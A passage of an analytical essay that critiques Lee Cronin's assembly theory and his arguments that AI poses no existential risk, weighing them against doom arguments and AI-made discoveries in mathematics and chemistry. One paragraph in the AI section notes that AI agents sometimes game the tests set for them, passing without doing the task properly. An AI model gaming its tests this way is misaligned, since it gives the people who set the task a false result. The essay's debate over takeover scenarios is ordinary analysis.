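Minerals pose a more serious problem. In *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, Hazen and colleagues calculated indices for molecule-like clusters that form in water, without life, before some minerals crystallise. The values ranged from 2 to 21, and clusters in the rare minerals ewingite and ilmajokite scored 21, the same as ATP.

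Kempes and colleagues answer that the calculation used idealised crystal units, and that defects prevent real crystals from containing identical copies. *Assembly Spaces* (Siebert, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a review from Walker's group, adds that the threshold of 15 came from mass spectrometry of organic molecules. Other materials may have different thresholds, and the review leaves open whether any threshold is universal.

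The point about defects does not address clusters that assemble in solution before a crystal forms. The point about organic molecules is better, but it concedes much of the chemists' 2021 claim that their method could detect molecular life whatever elements it was made of. If each kind of material needs its own threshold, someone must first calibrate it on samples known to be lifeless, which is difficult for an alien chemistry nobody has seen. Cronin's own molybdenum clusters, which form in vast numbers of identical copies without enzymes, would make a good test.

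Planetary scientists have been interested but cautious. *Science Objectives for Flagship-Class Mission Concepts*, a study for a possible mission to Saturn's moon Enceladus, calls the index a "compelling framework" and says it should work best alongside knowledge of the local geochemistry. *Proto-Biosignatures and Planetary Geochemical Metabolism* argues more firmly that complexity is ambiguous without geological context, because non-living chemistry can make complex mixtures and contamination can introduce complex molecules. For organic molecules, the index looks like a promising clue to life, but a mission would be wise to carry other tests.

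### Does the theory measure selection?

The 2023 paper's title describes assembly theory as explaining selection and evolution, and *A* is supposed to be the total amount of selection needed to produce a sample. Cronin uses "selection" unusually broadly, for any process in living or nonliving matter that makes some possible objects exist and persist rather than others. Kempes and colleagues include simple differences in the speed of chemical reactions. Biologists reserve the term for inherited differences that affect how many descendants an organism or gene leaves.

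Many evolutionary biologists were furious. Jaeger (2024), in *Assembly Theory*, describes colleagues calling the paper "nonsense" and "word salad" on social media, and some accusing its authors of creationism. Some of the anger later faded. In *Sunk without a trace* (Pharyngula, 2026), the biologist PZ Myers writes that when he got an email about a new critique of Cronin, his first thought was "Huh? Who?"

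Jaeger, a philosopher and evolutionary biologist in Vienna, takes a middle position that seems about right. He finds the theory intriguing and criticises people who condemned the paper after reading only the abstract. But he thinks it detects *bias*, meaning that some complex objects are more common than one would expect from the basic rules. The theory cannot distinguish between the possible causes of bias, which include natural selection, energy barriers that slow some reactions, structures that organise themselves as hurricanes do, accidents early in a small system, and factors the modeller forgot to include.

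Kempes and colleagues reply that the breadth is deliberate, because some kind of selection must have acted before genes existed. They add that nobody has shown that Jaeger's other causes can produce arbitrarily complex objects in large numbers without life. This is a fair defence of the index as a sign of life, but it does not show that *A* measures how much selection took place.

The simulations in the 2023 paper also do not show that more assembly means more selection, which Sharma and colleagues call a conjecture. They started with a single unit and repeatedly joined chains together. In one version the program picked both chains at random, and in the other it always used the newest chain. Over 25 runs of up to 10,000 steps, the second version explored a smaller share of the possible chains and reached more complex ones. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that always using the newest chain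 is "putting selection in by hand". This rule favours new chains whatever they can do, so the result shows that the measure responds to a bias the modellers built in.

Rutter et al. and Siebert et al. even change the equation, replacing *nᵢ* − 1 with *nᵢ* and leaving out objects that occur only once. This doubles the contribution of an object with two copies but makes almost no difference for the thousands of copies that a mass spectrometer needs. Experiments can't show which version is correct without an independent way to measure selection. One possible test would be to evolve RNA molecules in the laboratory over successive rounds, with selection of known strength, and see whether *A* rises accordingly.

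More fundamentally, Ozelim and colleagues in Zenil's group argue that selection is a relationship between an object and its environment, such as competition for resources, and that no property of the object alone can capture it. Kempes and colleagues reply that when a piece of DNA jumps around a genome, researchers can tell from its many copies that it works, without knowing what it does. But this relies on geneticists already knowing a lot about how DNA is copied, and a chemist with an unknown sample from another planet would have no such background.

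### Time and causation as physics

Cronin's largest claim is that assembly theory changes the definition of an object in physics. Physicists normally describe an object by its present state, but Sharma and colleagues define it by the ways it could have been built. They say this gives objects an "intrinsic" arrow of time, since the parts must exist before the whole. They say the theory leaves the laws of physics unaltered, although they hope it will lead to a new physics.

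Cronin and Walker go further and treat causation as a material property, with the assembly index as the amount of it in an object. They complain that existing physics has no concept of a cause and allows any object, however complex, to appear through a random fluctuation, even if the odds are extremely small. In their theory this cannot happen, because every object must be built in steps from things that already exist. Novelty is then fundamental, and determinism emerges later, as selection acts along lines of descent.

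They support this with a "threshold theorem". Suppose a sample contains *N_T* objects, an instrument needs *M* copies to detect one, and each object can turn into *b* others at every step. If every possibility is equally likely, copies become rarer with each step. The highest index that anyone could detect without selection is

a_M = ⌊ln(N_T / M) / ln(1 + b)⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. The mathematics is simple, and the conclusion that some limit exists follows from the assumptions. But the limit depends heavily on *b*, which is hard to know. With 10^23 objects and an instrument that needs 10,000 copies, the threshold is 62 if *b* is 1, 17 if *b* is 10, and 8 if *b* is 100. The theorem therefore cannot explain why the experimental threshold was about 15.

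The assumption that every possibility is equally likely is a bigger problem, because it never holds in real chemistry, with or without life. When Cronin's group simulated its molybdenum wheels, they appeared only if some reactions were much faster than others. Cronin and Walker's use of the word "selection" covers this, but then the theorem shows only that complex objects need some kind of bias. That does not imply their much stronger prediction that anything above the threshold is alive or a product of life. They left out unequal probabilities on the grounds that a threshold would still exist. It probably would, but it could be much higher.

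It is also misleading to describe the index as an object's history, because it is the length of the *shortest possible* route to the object, which may be nothing like the route that produced it. Yew trees make Taxol with enzymes, and chemists have made it by quite different reactions, but both products are the same molecule and so have the same index. At most, the index sets a minimum on how much history the object must have.

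To count as new physics, assembly theory would have to predict something that ordinary physics, chemistry and evolution do not. Cronin and Walker's main prediction is that nobody will find many copies of a very complex object that life did not make. Someone with conventional views would expect much the same, because a fluctuation with odds of one in 10^35 will not happen in practice. Finding such copies would count against the theory, unless its defenders responded by raising the threshold for that material.

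## His case against AI doom and AGI claims

Cronin says there is no chance that advanced AI will destroy humanity, and that machines with real intelligence do not exist yet. He gave his reasons most fully in a December 2023 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman. In October 2024 he debated Liron Shapira, whose podcast *Doom Debates* is about the risk of extinction from AI, and in January 2026 he discussed the subject with Wes Roth, who makes videos about AI. Some of his arguments come from assembly theory and some from the physicist David Deutsch's account of knowledge, while others have little to do with either.

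In *Artificial intelligence doesn't yet exist* (2023), an essay for the Royal Society of Edinburgh, Cronin calls AI a misnamed branch of computer science and applied mathematics, because nobody has a rigorous definition of the intelligence found in living things. He prefers the term "optimised search". On Fridman's podcast he called it "autonomous informatics", a name he uses "just to make people grumpy".

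### No mechanism, no probability

Cronin thinks nobody can estimate P(doom), the probability that advanced AI will destroy humanity. Astronomers can work out the odds of an asteroid strike because asteroids have hit the Earth before and gravity explains how. He sees no such mechanism for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general mental abilities of a human being. He compares the fear of AGI to a fear that someone might one day discover anti-gravity and the atmosphere would float away, which nobody worries about.

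Cronin is right that P(doom) is nothing like an astronomer's calculation. He mentioned a figure of 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that AI will kill everyone, and 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, adding that he might have Aaronson's figure wrong. Estimates that far apart are clearly personal judgements. But Cronin then gave his own estimate of zero. If nobody can give a probability without a mechanism, he can't give zero either. He also asked whether anyone would get into a lift that had a 2% chance of killing them. Presumably nobody would, which is a good reason to take even Aaronson's figure seriously.

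Cronin's figure of zero may come partly from assembly theory. Earlier in the conversation, he gave the same figure for the chance of a conscious brain forming through a random fluctuation, because that would skip the evolution needed to produce one. But engineers would build AGI in steps from existing systems, which is how complex things arise according to assembly theory. The anti-gravity comparison is weak for the same reason, since there is no basic anti-gravity machine that engineers are improving each year.

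People who worry about AI do propose mechanisms. Fridman pointed out that humans used their greater intelligence to dominate other species, and that people will give AI more control over power grids and weapons as it becomes more useful. Shapira argues that "godlike" AI is coming soon, that its developers will fail to align the first such systems with human interests, and that even aligned systems would lead to a lethal equilibrium. Each of these claims is open to dispute, especially the last. But Cronin's real complaint is that he finds the proposed mechanisms implausible, and to support that he needs a separate argument against each one.

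Cronin did argue against the paperclip scenario, a thought experiment in which a machine whose goal is making paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. He said the Earth has too little energy and material for this. He added that a virus that kills too efficiently kills all the hosts around it and then dies out, which he gave as the reason no virus has ended all life. The first point is reasonable if one takes the story literally, but a machine could do terrible damage long before it ran out of material. The second doesn't carry over to software, which doesn't need living hosts as a virus does.

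Cronin then said he would like an AI to run world politics so that it could work out the minimum number of nuclear weapons needed to prevent war. He was thinking aloud and apologised for how crazy it sounded, but this was the same kind of handover Fridman had been describing.

### Where intention comes from

Cronin considers it a category error to say that an AI makes decisions. He says that reasoning requires intention, and that the intention comes from whoever wrote the program or the prompt. Fridman suggested that someone could start a language model and let it keep talking without further prompts. Cronin answered that a person would still have started it, so the intention would lead back to that person.

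This explains where a goal came from, but an agent can have a goal without having invented it. Evolution gave humans hunger and fear, yet Cronin does not conclude that humans have no intentions. He also says nobody understands how people make decisions, which should make him less certain that machines can't make them.

The chapter list for Doom Debates' *Lee Cronin vs. Liron Shapira* (2024) shows about eleven minutes on agency and intent, including a comparison between a "RescueBot" and a clock. The comparison is helpful because a clock keeps turning whatever happens around it, whereas a robot searching a collapsed building changes its route when rubble blocks the way. Whether or not this counts as intention, it makes the robot much harder to stop with an obstacle.

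A system can also act against the wishes of the person who started it. AI agents sometimes game the tests people set them, for example by finding a way to pass without doing the task properly. Cronin could trace each task back to a person, but that person presumably wanted an honest result. We can't infer much about P(doom) from this, but AI systems can clearly behave in unwanted ways even if philosophers haven't agreed that machines have intentions.

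Cronin partly accepts this. When Fridman raised the unintended consequences of giving capable systems control, Cronin "fully" agreed that people need to think about them. It is hard to see how the category error then supports a probability of zero.

By 2026 he seems to have had a more detailed account of what machines lack. Geeky Gadgets' second-hand summary of the Roth interview reports that he described a hierarchy running from sensing and memory through consciousness and imagination to free will. He reportedly defined agency as making decisions in unpredictable surroundings, often because of an instinct to survive. This is clearer than "intention", but an AI agent can respond to changing circumstances without an instinct to survive.

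### Evolution and the chemical brain

According to Cronin, a second category error is to assume that the machines people build will be more intelligent than people. The only general intelligences anyone has found are products of evolution. He compares predictions of superintelligence to the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of tiny self-replicating robots made of atom-sized cogs, which he says failed because engineering principles do not carry over to molecules. He says the only working molecular machinery came from evolution. He also points out that a brain runs on 20 watts, while a computer cluster running ChatGPT needs thousands.

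The brain's energy efficiency is impressive, but it does not limit what a less efficient machine can do. The evolutionary argument is also weak, because only evolution had produced flight until people built balloons and aircraft. It is weaker still because Cronin uses the word "selection" so broadly that it seems to include training a neural network, which repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce its errors.

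Fridman's best reply was that a dangerous machine only has to be smart in the ways that matter for the damage it could do. Cronin had come close to saying this himself when he observed that chess computers beat everyone but nobody calls them superintelligent, and that machines may be "more capable" without being more intelligent. The distinction between capability and intelligence is sensible, but people who fear AI are mostly afraid of what it will be capable of.

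Cronin does expect AGI. "It's a matter of when and what hardware," he told Fridman, though he doubted that it would come soon or on present-day computers. He thinks intelligence grew out of a long sequence in which life began, cells joined into larger organisms, and animals started to move and sense what was coming towards them. They could then remember the past and imagine the future. His favourite example of the result is a nephew who likes to be called Bill. When Cronin called him Billy, the boy immediately called him "Leroy", Cronin's full first name, having worked out without any training that his uncle would dislike it just as much.

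Cronin's alternative to present hardware is a project called Chem Machina, after the film *Ex Machina*. He wants to engineer a gel that works as reprogrammable hardware, partly chemical and partly conventional. He hopes it will process much more information than present machines, combine knowledge from different fields, and train models "billions of times cheaper". Fridman introduced the idea as a route to conscious AI, but Cronin said he would never make an intelligence in Chem Machina, because it would have no neurons or glial cells, which support the neurons in a brain.

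Cheaper training would be a major achievement, but Cronin gave no experimental results to support the figure and did not explain why a gel should overcome the limits he attributes to software. Deutsch, whose views on knowledge he otherwise follows closely, believes an ordinary computer could run an AGI if someone found the right program. Cronin's insistence on different hardware must therefore have another source, probably his experience as a chemist. He partly admits this, saying the human brain is the only example he knows and that he may just be "boring and predictable".

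### Can a language model produce anything new?

Cronin's main criticism of language models is that they only recombine their training data. He says they mine the past, while the human brain can "mine the future".

He gave the example of a model trained to pick out prime numbers using all the primes between zero and 1,000. With some help, he said, it might begin to guess correctly, but it would not know what a prime number is and would never produce anything outside the data. Fridman objected that a system might generate an algorithm for finding primes. Cronin said he could settle the matter on a piece of paper, but moved on to the chemical brain without doing so. His example is fair to a small model trained only on a list of numbers. But a language model's training data also includes explanations of what primes are, and current models can easily write a program that finds primes missing from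 any list.

The thinking behind the example comes from Deutsch. In *The Fabric of Reality*, he retells Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken that expects food whenever the farmer appears, because the farmer has always brought some. One day the farmer wrings its neck. The chicken had plenty of data but no explanation of why the farmer was feeding it. Cronin says that language models are "just inductivists" in the same way, and that people who predict doom misunderstand what knowledge is. He thinks new knowledge begins with a proposed explanation, which someone then tests.

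This account of science is attractive, but it does not rule out machines. If a program proposed an explanation, tested it and gave it up when it failed, it would meet Deutsch's standard regardless of how engineers had trained it.

Cronin draws the rest of his argument from assembly theory. He thinks the future is open because a finite object, such as a golf ball, cannot store its own position to infinite precision, so the present doesn't contain enough information to determine what happens next. In his view, genuine novelty arises when objects with different histories meet, and the more their histories differ, the more novelty they produce.

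If this is true, it applies to computers as much as golf balls and brains. The point about histories may even favour language models, whose training combines texts from thousands of fields and authors who never met. Cronin acknowledged that combining fields this way might be enough, and said he "may be completely wrong". He had earlier discussed cellular automata, simple programs that repeatedly apply fixed rules to a grid of cells. He first dismissed their complexity as "just a number running", then decided that they mine novelty from the future, because with some rules nobody can predict the pattern without running the program. If he accepts this for a few lines of code, he can hardly rule it out for a language model.

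His own laboratory had produced another awkward example. The group calculated the electron density, the cloud of electrons around the atoms, for a large set of molecules and trained a model on the results. Given a cavity, such as the active site of a protein, the model starts from random noise and generates a density that fits. It optimizes for strong electrical attraction and as little overlap as possible between the two. A second model translates the density into a string of letters representing a molecule, which the chemputer can try to make. Cronin described the process as "a bit leaky" but good enough as a proof of principle.

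The training molecules had up to nine heavy (non-hydrogen) atoms, but the model generated plausible molecules with twelve. Cronin was delighted and conceded that AI can generate new entities, though he questioned how novel they were, because the cavity constrained them. This is very different from his claim that the prime-number model would never produce anything outside its data.

He then proposed a test, saying he would be "sold" if a system produced something truly novel that he could not have predicted, even with a full record of the past. He deserves credit for naming something that would change his mind, but the test is hard to apply. If the record includes the program, its inputs and any random numbers it used, someone could run it again and get the same output, so ordinary software would fail however brilliant the result. If rerunning the program doesn't count as prediction, many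 simple programs would pass. Nobody has a full record of a human brain, so nobody knows whether people would pass.

### Results from mathematics and chemistry

A more practical approach is to look at what AI has discovered. 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science, asks whether some choice of true or false values for *n* variables satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2^*n* attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the worst cases would always take exponential time. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) introduces the hypothesis for general readers.

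The hypothesis turned out to be wrong. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*. The method can also count all the solutions, which is a harder problem. An internal Claude model discovered it, and the result has a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. According to the page, humans understand "some parts" of the work.

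OpenAI had announced its own refutation of the hypothesis a day earlier. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is no better than trying every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. The algorithm therefore has no practical use. Its importance is theoretical, because many proofs that other problems are hard relied on the hypothesis.

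This is strong evidence against the claim that language models can only return what people put in. Much of the existing research assumed the hypothesis, and the model disproved it. Cronin could still say that the proof recombines known techniques, and it does have 92 references. But human proofs do too, and being limited to recombination matters little if recombination can overturn a central assumption of a field.

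The examples from chemistry are closer to Cronin's own work. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Maria, an AI system and automated laboratory from the company Molecule.one, found a surprising additive that improved the yield of Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction used to make some drugs, for more than 80% of the starting materials tested. S. Jastrzebski writes in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* that the system had a very open-ended goal and that the project took three months from first idea to finished paper. According to Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, the AI also picked the research area and rated its own proposals.

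Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 then worked with Maria on a new process that turns amines and aldehydes, two common types of chemical, into carbon-linked frameworks for possible drugs. The process forms a bond through nitrogen and then deletes the nitrogen, in one pot. Molecule.one says that conceiving and validating it took 31 days. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* reports that most of the products have no exact match in two large catalogues of compounds. That shows the molecules are unusual, but making a new molecule does not always require a new idea.

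Cronin has a better answer to these results than to the one in mathematics. In his 2023 essay he argued that novelty comes from the physical environment, and that his group found more of it by using AI to control reactions than by using AI to generate molecules. He suggested that randomly sampling the environment might bring true novelty into AI. Maria could run experiments, so a surprising additive fits this view fairly well, but the 3-SAT algorithm was found without any physical experiments.

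Cronin may still be right about much of what language models produce. Even the surprising additive improved a reaction chemists already used. But he presented true novelty as impossible for them, and one good counterexample is enough to refute that.

### Walker's different conclusion

Sara Walker works on assembly theory with Cronin but does not share his view of AI. In *AI Is Life*, she argues that technology belongs to the same lineage as living things. ChatGPT could not exist without human language, just as a raven could not exist without the earlier evolution of feathers, and both are products of billions of years of selection. She uses "life" for anything that only evolution can produce, including a dead cat, and reserves "alive" for things that actively take part in evolution.

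Calling ChatGPT life is less startling under this definition, which also counts a pencil as life. Walker makes the bolder claim that AI may be part of a major evolutionary transition, comparable to single cells joining into larger organisms. People already use technology to extend their senses, and she thinks they are now giving it some of their minds' functions, creating something like a planet-scale brain. She does not estimate P(doom), and a major transition could be good or bad for the organisms involved. But her account is hard to reconcile with Cronin's remark that AI is a bit like the printing press, which people feared until they realised it only made books.

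Cronin and Walker's 2026 paper is closer to Walker's position. They describe intelligent and technological forms as derivatives of life, and call the origin of life and the emergence of technology from biology the two most significant transitions in the Earth's evolution. Assembly theory is therefore compatible with both views of AI, and neither the assembly index nor the copy number measures intelligence, intention or danger.

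### Fake people, fake data and regulation

Cronin does think people can do harm with AI. He told Fridman that he worries about fake users, fake data and people using AI to manipulate others. He wants a way to verify that data are real and users are human. According to Geeky Gadgets, his concerns in 2026 also included political propaganda, social bias, jobs and inequality.

This is a change from the 2023 essay, where he said it was wrong to describe AI as biased, potentially dangerous or in need of ethical approval. He wrote that data sets can be biased, but he found it hard to see why anyone should need ethical approval "to do matrix multiplication". If the summary of the Roth interview is accurate, he now takes the harms more seriously but still attributes them to the people who use AI.

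He is less consistent on regulation. He told Fridman that regulating AI was "nonsensical", like regulating Excel, and agreed with the AI researcher Yann LeCun that it made no more sense than regulating jet engines before their invention. He suspects that some people who don't believe in AI doom invoke it to push for rules that would stop humans generating knowledge. His "pet theory" is that technology companies talk about the dangers of AI to distract from the harm done by social media. Some of them may well have such motives, but that doesn't show whether the danger is real.

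In the same conversation, Cronin said he was "happy to be regulated" to make sure bad actors could not misuse the systems he creates, giving Chem Machina as an example. He also wished people in AI would learn from the field of chemical and biological weapons, where there is a consensus that nobody should do certain things. This is a better comparison than Excel, and it supports more regulation than he seems to want. Heating and stirring are as harmless in themselves as matrix multiplication, but governments still restrict what chemists may make with them, even before anyone uses the product.
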